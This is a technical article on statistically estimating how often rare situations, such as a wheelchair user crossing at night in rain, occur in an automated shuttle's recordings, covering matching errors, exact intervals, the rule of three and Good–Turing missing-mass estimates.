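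Some tags stand for numerical ranges. In the highD study, "slower" means more than 5 meters per second slower than the vehicle under study. An analyst can also state such ranges directly. For the shuttle, they might be street-level light below 10 lux, rainfall above 0.5 mm an hour and a person crossing within 30 meters ahead. The analyst can then easily change a threshold and see how the count changes. If the count fell from 24 to 9 when the rainfall limit rose from 0.5 to 1 mm an hour, the analyst would need a good reason for choosing either limit.

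This method depends on which parameters the analyst picks. UN Regulation 157, on approving automated driving systems, proposes simulating parameterized scenarios to set a benchmark, and gives three examples without specifying their parameters in detail. De Gelder and Op den Camp write in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* that the choice of parameters has a significant influence. Some things, such as a wheelchair, also have no natural scale.

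Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations, so there are soon too few clips to cover them all. Five parameters with ten ranges each make 100,000 combinations, which leaves an average of barely one kept clip per combination. None of de Gelder and colleagues' four coverage metrics uses parameter values. They cite a metric by Glasmacher and colleagues that does and call it promising, but say that full coverage may be impractical unless the number of parameters is small.

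### Similarity in a learned representation

A neural network can turn an image or a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. An analyst can then type "wheelchair user crossing at night in rain" and retrieve the clips whose embeddings are closest to the phrase's embedding, even if nobody thought to create a tag for that situation in advance.

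Simple versions work badly on traffic. Davidson and colleagues tried CLIP, a widely used model that embeds images and text together, and accepted an object as a match if its similarity to the description was above a threshold for more than half the time it was tracked. Log balanced accuracy was 51 to 53% on automatically tracked objects. Keeping every object of the named class and ignoring the rest of the description did about as well, at 53%. They gave CLIP only a picture of the object, without its surroundings or movement. They also tried a detector, which tended to report an object even when none fitted the description. They attribute this to its training images, which all contained the object described.

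Newer systems combine programs with image models. In AutoMine (*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the search program. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, identifies details that position tracks don't include, such as whether it is raining or what a person is carrying. AutoMine then runs the program on real logs and revises it based on what it retrieved. With all these additions, log balanced accuracy on the validation logs rose from 68% to 80%. The highest published figure in the 2026 contest on the same benchmark was 81%, from another team.

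Small changes in a description's wording can change what it matches. Cao and colleagues let a model rephrase each description but forbade it to replace "passing" with "overtaking" or "stopped" with "parked". Another problem is that programs with many relational checks take a long time to run (*SMc2f*, 2026).

Newer models will probably score higher, but rare situations would require much higher scores. Suppose a matcher found 81% of the matching clips and wrongly accepted 19% of the others. From the shuttle's 120,000 clips, it would return about 19 of the 24 real crossings and about 22,800 false ones. Annotators would have four-fifths fewer clips to watch, but the number of clips returned could not be used to estimate exposure.

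### Why distance is not a probability

Similarity scores invite a shortcut, in which the analyst finds the closest item in the data and takes its closeness as a sign of how likely the situation is. Mascia and colleagues measured closeness for their aviation hazard generator, HaGen, but for a different purpose. HaGen describes each scenario as a set of factors, such as icing or night, and a narrative. They took 9,964 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, held back 1,993 of them, and compared each generated scenario with the closest held-back report. For the factors they used the Jaccard distance:

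d = 1 − (number of factors in both) / (number of factors in either)

Jaccard distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The researchers compared the narratives using BARTScore, which uses a language model to rate how well one text paraphrases another. The version of HaGen they preferred had an average Jaccard distance of 0.54, so a scenario and its nearest report shared, on average, a little under half of their combined factors.

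They treat this as a test of whether a situation is realistic, not of how likely it is. They distinguish probability from their plausibility score, which depends on how many combinations of the proposed causes have occurred with the outcome at least once. A combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times. The score in their worked example is 1.5, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. The reports can't be used to estimate frequencies either, because people submit them voluntarily and catastrophic cases are under-represented.

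Distance and frequency can diverge widely. Suppose 1,000 clips differ only in rainfall: 900 are dry, 99 show between 1 and 10 mm an hour, and one shows 20 mm an hour. An analyst wants to know how common rainfall is at 0.2 mm an hour (drizzle) and at 20.1 mm an hour (a downpour).

| Situation | Distance to nearest clip | Clips within 0.5 mm an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drizzle, 0.2 mm an hour | 0.2 | 900 of 1,000 |
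| Downpour, 20.1 mm an hour | 0.1 | 1 of 1,000 |

The downpour is closer to its nearest clip, yet conditions like it are 900 times rarer. The distance to the nearest clip shows only that one similar clip exists, and it shrinks as the dataset grows even if every frequency stays the same. To get a frequency, the analyst has to count the clips within a fixed radius, as in the last column, or fit a density, which is a function whose integral over a range gives the probability of that range.

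### Comparing operating data with training data

SafeML applies distances to batches of data while a system is running. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed it to warn operators when a classifier's inputs have drifted too far from its training data. It works as follows:

1. For each input feature and each class, store the cumulative distribution of the training data, which gives the share of values at or below any level.
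2. In operation, collect a batch of inputs and compute the same curves, using the classifier's own decisions as the classes.
3. Measure the distance between the old and new curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, for example, is the largest vertical gap between them.
4. Trust the classifier if the distance is below a threshold, collect more data if it is slightly above, and call in a human or a backup system if it is far above.

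Such a distance may show that the shuttle's surroundings have changed, but it doesn't measure how often the shuttle meets a wheelchair user. Several of these distances can exceed one, so they aren't probabilities.

SafeML also has problems in its intended use. The original method came without guidance on choosing the threshold or the batch size. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues tried to address this with statistical power calculations in *Keep your Distance* (2022). *Q-SafeML* (2025) still describes threshold tuning as a challenge, though it notes that a German standard, DIN SPEC 92005, cites SafeML.

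A deeper weakness is that SafeML compares one feature at a time and averages the results, so it can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose 20% of training clips were dark and 10% were wet, independently, so that 2% were both. If all the rain in operation falls after dark and the two shares stay the same, 10% of clips are both. Clips that are both dark and wet are then five times as common, but the distance for each feature is still zero. Aslansefat and colleagues tested SafeML on a dataset in which the class depends on how two features combine. The distances gave accuracy estimates between 0.76 and 0.99 for a simple linear classifier whose true accuracy averaged 0.59.

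Images pose a further problem because individual pixels make poor features. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) instead used the output of the classifier's last layer, and replaced the fixed threshold with a curve relating distance to expected error. They fitted the curve on traffic signs with artificial fog and frost, then tested it on blurred signs. The method accepted at most one bad batch, but between 5 of 13 and 17 of 23 of its rejections were mistaken, depending on the distance measure. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a model's decline with certainty from unlabeled data, so better tuning can't remove such errors entirely.

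### Correcting the count for matching errors

When software does the matching, an analyst can correct the count if two error rates are known. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true matches that the matcher accepts. The false-match rate, f, is the share of other clips that it accepts by mistake. If the true share of matching clips is θ, the share that the matcher accepts is

p = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

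and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. Researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it works only if s is larger than f, meaning the matcher does better than guessing.

If a situation occurs in 2 of 100,000 clips, a matcher with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 will accept, on average, 1.8 true matches and 10 false ones. The raw count of about 12 is six times the true count, and most of the accepted clips don't show the situation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the share below which raw counts are too high as f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the false-match rate and s is the sensitivity.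 Here that share is about 1 in 1,000, so this matcher overcounts any situation rarer than that.

The formula corrects an average of 11.8 accepted clips to 2. But the number of false matches varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about three, which is more than the number of true matches. About one time in four, the matcher would accept fewer than 10 clips, and the corrected count would be negative.

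The analyst also has to know f very precisely. Even if a check of 3,000 non-matching clips found no false matches, f could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100 false matches in the 100,000 clips. Published calibration sets are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses 164 human-labeled pairs to estimate GPT-5.4's error rates in judging whether points from two reviewers were similar, then corrects the model's judgments of 65,704 pairs. In the labeled set, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. Those error rates may be good enough when matches are common, but a false-match rate of 3 in 94 would produce about 3,800 false crossings in the shuttle's data.

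Inclusion weights amplify the error from false matches. If f is 1 in 10,000, the shuttle's 60,000 unflagged clips would contribute about six false matches. Each would count 59 times, adding 354 crossings to a true estimate of 82. The analyst should therefore correct the counts for flagged and unflagged clips separately before weighting them.

Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which leaves the formula with no detections to correct. A matcher that finds each crossing with probability 0.2 will miss all of five crossings about a third of the time.

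Error rates from one dataset may not hold in another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case study in which the same judge was far better at telling correct biology answers from incorrect ones for one model than for another. The difference s − f was 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Using one model's error rates for both can reverse which model appears more accurate. The correction divides by s − f, so mistakes in the error rates distort the corrected estimate more when that difference is small.

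For rare situations, it is usually better to have people check every clip the matcher accepts. Watching 12 ten-second clips takes two minutes and removes nearly all the false matches. The analyst then divides the confirmed count by the matcher's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity requires true matches found without the matcher, and the shuttle's annotators have 24. If the matcher finds 18 of them, its sensitivity is about 0.75, and the developers could run it over the full archive.

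But 23 of those 24 crossings come from flagged clips, and the matcher may do much worse on the unflagged ones, where the detector may have missed the person. If people confirmed 18 crossings among all the unflagged clips, the true number would be 24 at a sensitivity of 0.75 and 60 at a sensitivity of 0.3. One known unflagged crossing is too few to estimate the sensitivity on those clips, so the annotators would have to find more without the matcher.

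## Counting situations seen often, seldom or never

Even if the weights are right and people have confirmed every match, the estimate of 0.0082 crossings an hour may be far from the true rate because it is based on only 24 clips. Another 10,000 hours on the same routes would have produced a different number. An interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the estimate from the true rate. Such error hardly matters for a situation that appears thousands of times in the data, but many situations on a hazard list appear only a few times or never.

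### Two models of a count

Suppose an analyst checks n independent clips, each with the same probability p of showing the situation. The number of matches k then follows a binomial distribution:

P(k matches) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This suits anything that comes in separate trials, such as requests to a chatbot. For events in continuous time, the usual model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. Over T hours the expected number is μ = λ × T, and

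P(k events) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

For rare situations, the two models give almost identical results if μ = n × p, so the simpler Poisson formula also works for clips.

### Exact intervals and priors

The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error of a Poisson count k is about √k, so one match gives an interval from −0.96 to 2.96. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. Zero matches give an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the situation never occurs.

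Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated language-model evaluations whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the intervals are less reliable for rare situations. If the expected number of matches is one, 37% of samples contain none, and each of those gives a zero-width interval.

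An exact interval (called Clopper–Pearson in the binomial case) comes straight from the distribution. The lower limit is the μ at which k or more matches would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the μ at which k or fewer would. For a single match:

- Lower limit: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025
- Upper limit: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.6

A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses which proportions seemed likely before the count. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* is a convenient prior for a proportion. After *k* matches in *n* clips, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with mean (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*). The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen *a* matches and *b* non-matches. Bowyer and colleagues use *a* = *b* = 1, the uniform prior, under which every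 proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, with *a* = *b* = ½.

The table gives 95% intervals for the expected number of matches in 60,000 clips.

| Matches found | Textbook | Exact | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0.025 to 3.7 | 0.0005 to 2.5 |
| 1 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.24 to 5.6 | 0.11 to 4.7 |
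| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 5.5 to 18.4 | 5.1 to 17.7 |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 81 to 122 | 82 to 122 | 82 to 121 |

The choice of method makes little difference at 100 matches but matters a good deal at zero or one, where it affects the posterior mean even more than the interval. With no matches, the uniform prior gives a mean of about one match and the Jeffreys prior about half a match. Each unflagged match represents 59 crossings in the shuttle's recordings, so an analyst who found no unflagged matches and used the uniform prior would report 23 + 59 = 82 crossings, the same total as the weighted estimate from one real match.

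The uniform prior is also implausible here, because it gives even odds that more than half of all clips show a wheelchair user crossing at night in rain. An analyst who has real prior evidence, such as counts from street cameras, would do better to use it and show how much the estimate changes under another prior.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, because exact intervals are usually wider than they need to be. That is good advice for comparing models, but for a hazard the wider interval is probably safer. In any case, for rare situations the exact upper limit is practically the same as the uniform prior's.

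### When nothing turns up

With zero matches, only the upper limit is of interest, so the analyst can put the whole 5% error on that side. The bound is the p at which n independent clips would all miss the situation 5% of the time:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Zero matches in 60,000 clips gives an upper bound of 1 in 20,000. The same rule lies behind the 300,000 failure-free hours in ISO 21448's worked calculation, since 3/300,000 is one in 100,000. (The table's 3.7 is higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

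Drug regulators also use the rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance recommends it over the rate of spontaneous reports for assigning a frequency to a side effect first detected after a drug goes on sale. The article warns that this can make a side effect not seen in trials look more common than it is. A trial of 300 people in which no one has the side effect gives a bound of 1 in 100, even if the true risk is one in a million. Likewise, a shuttle analyst who finds no wheelchair users in hail and no escaped horses in 60,000 clips will get a bound of 1 in 20,000 for both. The bound depends only on the sample size, so anyone who enters it in a hazard table as an estimate will rank hazards by how much data the developers checked.

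### The interval for the shuttle

The developers kept every flagged clip, so the 23 flagged matches are a complete count for the recorded hours and can be treated as fixed. The uncertainty comes from the single unflagged match. Multiplying the exact limits for one match by its weight of 59 gives 1.5 and 329 crossings. Adding 23 to each and dividing by 10,000 hours gives an interval of about 0.0024 to 0.035 crossings per hour, or one every 28 to 410 hours.

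Here is what the same calculation would have given if the random draw had turned out slightly differently:

| Unflagged matches | Estimate per hour | 95% interval per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 to 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.0082 | 0.0024 to 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.0141 | 0.0037 to 0.045 |

Most of the estimate depends on one clip, but the intervals overlap widely. If there had been no unflagged matches, the upper limit would still have been ten times the estimate, and reporting only the 0.0023 would have left that out.

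An interval that treats the 23 flagged crossings as fixed applies only to the recorded hours. In future service the number of flagged crossings will also vary, so the analyst needs an interval for a sum of two Poisson counts with different weights. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, an article on age-adjusted death rates, explains that an exact interval is known for a plain sum of independent Poisson counts but not for a weighted sum. It reports that only one approximate method, by Fay and Feuer, had maintained its stated coverage in every setting studied, though its intervals were often too wide.

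Waymo has the same problem when it estimates how often its vehicles misbehave. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes how software picks out candidate events and people review a random share of each group of candidates. Each confirmed event is then weighted by one over the share of its group that was reviewed. The most important kinds of event typically have counts below five to ten. In simulations of rare events with little of the review complete, 90% intervals from the textbook formula and from the bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model, contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. Intervals from Fay and Feuer's gamma method contained it 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide as the bootstrap's.

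For the shuttle, the gamma method works as follows:

1. Add up weight² × count over the two groups to get the variance: 1² × 23 + 59² × 1 = 3,504.
2. For the lower limit, take the 2.5% point of a gamma distribution with mean 82 and that variance, which is 9.3 crossings.
3. For the upper limit, add one imaginary match with the largest weight, making the mean 141 and the variance 6,985, and take the 97.5% point, which is 346 crossings.

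The result is 0.0009 to 0.035 per hour. The upper limit agrees with the simpler calculation. The lower limit is lower than it needs to be, since the 23 flagged crossings on their own support a rate of at least 0.0015. Waymo's model also assumes that the software finds every real event. The shuttle's estimate avoids this assumption by including unflagged clips.

Labeling more unflagged clips would narrow the interval. If annotators checked 600,000 clips instead of 60,000, each match would represent 5.9 crossings. If they found ten matches, the estimate would still be 82 crossings, but the interval would be 0.0051 to 0.013 per hour. At the pace assumed earlier, the extra labeling would take three annotators about four and a half months.

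### When clips are not separate trials

Both models assume that clips are independent, but clips from one drive are not, because they share the weather, the route and often the same people. If it is raining in one clip, it is probably raining in the next, so 30 clips from one drive carry less information about rain than 30 clips from 30 drives.

A common correction replaces the number of clips with an effective sample size:

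effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of clips per drive and ρ is the correlation between two clips from the same drive. Kish's formula, used earlier, corrects for unequal weights rather than dependence. Suppose the 60,000 unflagged clips came from 2,000 drives, 30 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is then 3.9, and the effective sample size is about 15,400. With zero matches, the rule of three would give a bound of about 1 in 5,100 instead of 1 in 20,000.

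Estimating ρ is difficult because one match can't show whether matches cluster. The analyst has to estimate it from a more common situation, such as any pedestrian crossing at night in rain. Cluster-adjusted standard errors have the same weakness, because they add a term for pairs of results from the same cluster, and a single match provides no pair of matches from which to measure dependence. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with several questions about each passage of text and found that neither ordinary nor cluster-adjusted standard errors gave correct coverage on small datasets. They favor a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. For a chatbot, the clusters would be conversations or users.

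Counting encounters instead of clips, as in the shuttle's count of 24, removes the dependence between clips of the same event. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) do this by using tags to find when each encounter starts and ends.

Separate encounters can still cluster. Suppose the shuttle's 23 flagged crossings all happened on eight wet evenings, when a clinic's late session ended just as the shuttle passed. The average rate is the same, but the number of independent events is closer to eight than to 23. The exact interval for 23 independent events is 14.6 to 34.5. For eight it is 3.5 to 15.8, or roughly 10 to 45 crossings at just under three crossings per evening. The true interval is even wider because the number of crossings per evening also varies.

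### Situations reported because nobody saw them

The rule of three holds for a situation the analyst chose before looking at the data, but it fails when the analyst picks the entries with no matches out of a long hazard list and gives each a bound of 3/n.

Suppose the list has 200 situations, each with a true probability of 5/n. Each has a 0.7% chance of never appearing in n clips, so on average between one and two of the 200 will be missing from the data, and there is a 74% chance that at least one will be. The reported bound of 3/n is applied only to the missing situations, and it is wrong for all of them because their true probability is 5/n.

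The simple remedy is to divide the 5% error among all the situations on the list. With M situations and an error rate α, the bound becomes

ln(M/α) / n

For 200 situations and α = 0.05, this bound is 8.3/n. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, point out that counting only the situations with no matches brings the selection problem back. In the example, the bound would be 3/n if one situation were missing and 3.7/n if two were, both below the true probability of 5/n.

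An analyst may not know how many kinds of situation there are. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derived a bound that doesn't depend on the number of kinds, as long as each item belongs to exactly one. The probabilities of all the kinds then add up to one, so only a limited number of them can be large. The derivation has four steps:

1. Replace the largest unseen probability with a quantity that can't be smaller: raise every unseen probability to a power r, add them up and take the r-th root.
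2. A kind with probability p stays unseen in n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected sum in step 1 is the sum of pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds. Because the probabilities add up to one, this is at most qʳ⁻¹ × (1 − q)ⁿ, where q = (r − 1) / (r − 1 + n).
3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean divided by α with probability at most α. The bound is therefore [qʳ⁻¹ × (1 − q)ⁿ / α]^(1/r).
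4. Choose the r that makes the bound smallest.

Painsky's example is a New Zealand report on 58 new cancer cases among Maori women under 30. The report divided cancers into 75 types, 38 of which did not occur. The uncorrected rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.052 on the share of each missing type. Dividing the allowed error among all 75 types raises the bound to 0.126, and Painsky's method gives 0.089.

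The correction grows slowly with the sample size. Painsky's formula gives a bound of 5.2/n for 58 items, 7.8/n for 1,000 and about 11.6/n for 60,000, the size of the shuttle's unflagged sample. This last bound is almost four times the rule of three. Painsky also shows that no fixed bound could be much smaller and still hold for every distribution. If the analyst has a definite list of situations, dividing the allowed error among them may give a smaller bound. With 60,000 clips, it does so for any list of up to about 5,000 situations.

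Painsky's bound also requires each clip to belong to exactly one category, but a single clip can show a wheelchair user, low sun and a cyclist. Colombi and colleagues studied data in which each item may belong to several categories or none. They proved that if the number of categories is unlimited, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone. Their bound for that case also uses the average number of categories observed per item. If the number of categories is finite but uncertain, the analyst can safely overestimate it. In their simulations, a bound that used the observed counts got noticeably worse only when the assumed number was more than about three times the true one.

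For a list of 200 hazards, any situation missing from both the flagged clips and the sample of unflagged ones would get an upper bound of 8.3 × 59 = 490 events in 10,000 hours, or 0.049 per hour. The uncorrected rule would have given 0.018 per hour. Each bound applies to a single missing situation, and none of them estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything the data left out.

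## Estimating how much has never been recorded

A hazard list contains only situations that somebody thought of. The shuttle will also meet situations that are on no list and in no recording. Nobody can list these, but an analyst can estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of situation absent from the recordings. The estimate requires only the sample size and the number of kinds of situation that appear exactly once in the sample.

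### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / n

Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 encounters at random from the shuttle's recordings and sorts them into kinds. If 120 kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 120/10,000, or 1.2%, so about one new encounter in 83 would be of a kind the sample doesn't contain. At 20 encounters an hour, that is about one every four hours.

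Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives the formula by leaving out one item at a time:

1. The expected missing mass is the probability that one more item, drawn after the first n, is of a kind not found among them.
2. The analyst has no extra item, but can set aside each of the n items in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other n − 1.
3. The kind is absent from the others exactly when it appears once in the whole sample.
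4. The share of items that turn out to be new in this way is therefore the number of kinds seen once, divided by n.

Each check uses n − 1 items, so the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample of that size. For the full sample of n items, it is too high on average by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points here.

The same reasoning can correct the probabilities of rare kinds that did appear. The total probability of all kinds seen k times is about (k + 1) × (number of kinds seen k + 1 times) / n. If 40 kinds appeared twice, the 120 kinds seen once have a total probability of about 2 × 40 / 10,000, or 0.8%. Their raw share of the sample is 1.2%, so raw shares overestimate the probability of a typical kind seen once by 50%.

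*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the count to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the paper expects a base model (one trained only to imitate text) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. By the Good–Turing estimate, about a fifth of the birthday statements in new text would be missing from the training data, so a model that imitates such text has to invent those dates. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it no longer imitates the text.

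### How far the estimate can be wrong

If the counts of different kinds vary independently, the standard error is about √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. For the shuttle that is √200 / 10,000, or 0.14 percentage points, so the missing mass is probably between 0.9% and 1.5%.

A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, proved that with probability 1 − δ the missing mass exceeds the estimate by no more than

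(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / n)

With 10,000 encounters and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 5 percentage points, so the guaranteed upper limit is 6.3%. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 points would take about 26 million encounters.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out the bias exactly. They showed that the expected missing mass is

f₁ / C(n, 1) − f₂ / C(n, 2) + f₃ / C(n, 3) − … + remainder

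Here fₖ is the expected number of kinds seen k times, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The Good–Turing estimate is the first term. The remainder shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how often the observed kinds appeared. For the shuttle, the second term is less than one in a million, which makes the bias negligible.

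Using all the terms removes nearly all the bias but barely changes the overall error, because most of that error is random variation. Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a search program that combines the counts in other ways to reduce the total error. They tested it on six distributions with 200 kinds each, using samples of 100, 200 and 400 items. The mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, so a typical error was about a tenth smaller. For samples of 100 items from the most skewed distribution, the mean squared error was slightly larger than Good–Turing's. Traffic is also very skewed, so the simple formula is probably good enough for the shuttle.

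For hazards, the relative error can matter more than the error in percentage points. A missing mass of one in a million is ten times as large as one in ten million, though both round to zero percent. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, even with unlimited data. The proof constructs distributions that can produce identical samples although their missing masses differ by a factor of 1.4, so any estimator must be wrong about at least one of them.

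Good–Turing achieves a small relative error in large samples if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning many rare kinds that together have substantial probability. The relative error does not become small if each kind is half as common as the one before, because the number of kinds seen once then averages about 1.4 however large the sample size n is, and the estimate is usually zero, 1/n or 2/n. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

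### When one event fills several clips

The leave-one-out argument assumes that items are independent. If the analyst used 10,000 consecutive clips instead of random encounters, and every situation lasted at least two clips, no kind would appear exactly once. The estimate would be zero even if the shuttle had encountered only a small part of the situations in its city.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how far the Good–Turing estimate can fall below the true missing mass. It analyzes a process that usually stays in its current state but switches to a random one with a small probability p at each step. With enough equally likely states, the true missing mass averages at least 75%, while the Good–Turing estimate averages at most p. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this if the number of states is also large.

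Their remedy is to leave out a window of neighbors along with each item, then check whether the item's kind appears outside the window. Suppose a street parade fills six consecutive clips and never recurs. Good–Turing counts none of these clips as new because their kind appears six times, whereas the windowed method counts all six. The window has to be long enough that items outside it are nearly independent of the item being checked. Pananjady and colleagues proved their error bound only for windows chosen without looking at the data, so an analyst who tunes the window on the same recordings loses the guarantee.

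For the shuttle, a natural window is the whole drive. The analyst would calculate the share of clips whose kind appears in no other drive. If roadworks or bad weather last several days, it would be safer to leave out the whole week.

### Blind-spot mass

A kind that appears once or twice isn't missing, but it may still be too rare for a model to learn or for testers to check. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore proposed in April 2026 to measure the total probability of all kinds with fewer than τ examples:

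B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all kinds x that appear fewer than τ times

With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. They applied the measure to three datasets:

- 1,674 windows of motion data from wrist-worn sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking, climbing stairs and falling
- 1,533 five-second windows from two people in PAMAP2, a public dataset of body-worn sensors, covering 14 activities
- 275 hospital admissions from a public sample of the MIMIC-IV database, which they sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code

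Blind-spot mass at a threshold of 5 was 0.949 for both the wrist data and the hospital data. Pal and colleagues concluded that about 95% of what such systems encounter in use has too little support in the data, and that this is a general property of deployed machine learning.

The figure depends heavily on how finely Pal and colleagues divided the data. In PAMAP2 they began with the 14 activities, then split these by the tilt of the sensor to get 44 states, and by the intensity of movement to get 78. Blind-spot mass rose as the states became finer. But a state below the threshold of 5 holds at most four windows, so with 78 states, at most 312 of the 1,533 windows, or 20%, can be in states below the threshold. With 14 states the limit is 4%. To reach 0.949 on the wrist data, they must have divided 1,674 windows into at least about 400 states, which leaves roughly four windows per state.

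An even finer division would put every window in its own state, making the blind-spot mass 100%. Merging diagnosis codes into broader groups would lower the hospital figure. Because the choice of states can produce almost any value, the agreement between the two datasets shows little about wearables or hospitals.

The calculation also differs from the Good–Turing estimate named in the work's title. Pal and colleagues state that they used plug-in probabilities, taking each state's share of the sample as its true probability. This gives any state that never appeared a probability of zero, so B(1) is zero whatever the data.

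A better estimate leaves out each item in turn and counts the other examples of its kind. An item has fewer than τ others exactly when its kind appears at most τ times in the whole sample, so the Good–Turing estimate of B(5) is the share of items whose kind appears one to five times. The plug-in figure includes only kinds that appear one to four times, and correcting this would leave the 0.949 unchanged or raise it.

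Overlap between windows also makes coverage look better than it is. The PAMAP2 windows last five seconds and start every 2.5 seconds, so neighboring windows share half their data. Someone who climbs stairs once for 15 seconds produces five windows, which is enough to meet the threshold. Counting episodes or people instead of windows would avoid this.

The samples may also not reflect real use. Forward and backward falls each make up 7.3% of the wrist data, a far larger share than they take up in anyone's day. Those shares result from how the developers collected the data, so blind-spot mass calculated from them can't be a share of the situations that will occur in use.

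Pal and colleagues also use blind-spot mass to derive a "coverage-imposed" ceiling on accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy in supported states + B × accuracy in blind states

This equation holds for any model, but it sets a ceiling only if the analyst knows or assumes the accuracy in blind states. A model that has learned to recognize stair climbing may do well at a sensor tilt that was rare in its training data. Blind-spot mass is probably most useful for comparing datasets using the same set of states, or for finding which states need more examples.

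### Waiting until every type has appeared

Developers also want to know when they can stop collecting data. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treated this as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets of football pictures someone must buy to complete the set. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share.
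2. Add one imaginary, undiscovered type with an assumed probability p, and scale down the other shares to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type has appeared at least once, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, by which 95% of the simulations have finished. If the dataset has more than S scenarios and no further type has turned up, stop collecting.

They tried this on four distributions, three of them invented and one based on real driving data.

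*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to highD, the German motorway recordings, using scenario types that a neural network had learned. Each scenario is three seconds of positions and speeds for one vehicle and up to eight others around it. The network converts the scenario into a list of 64 numbers and assigns it to the nearest entry in a "codebook". Each entry defines one type, or cluster, of scenario.

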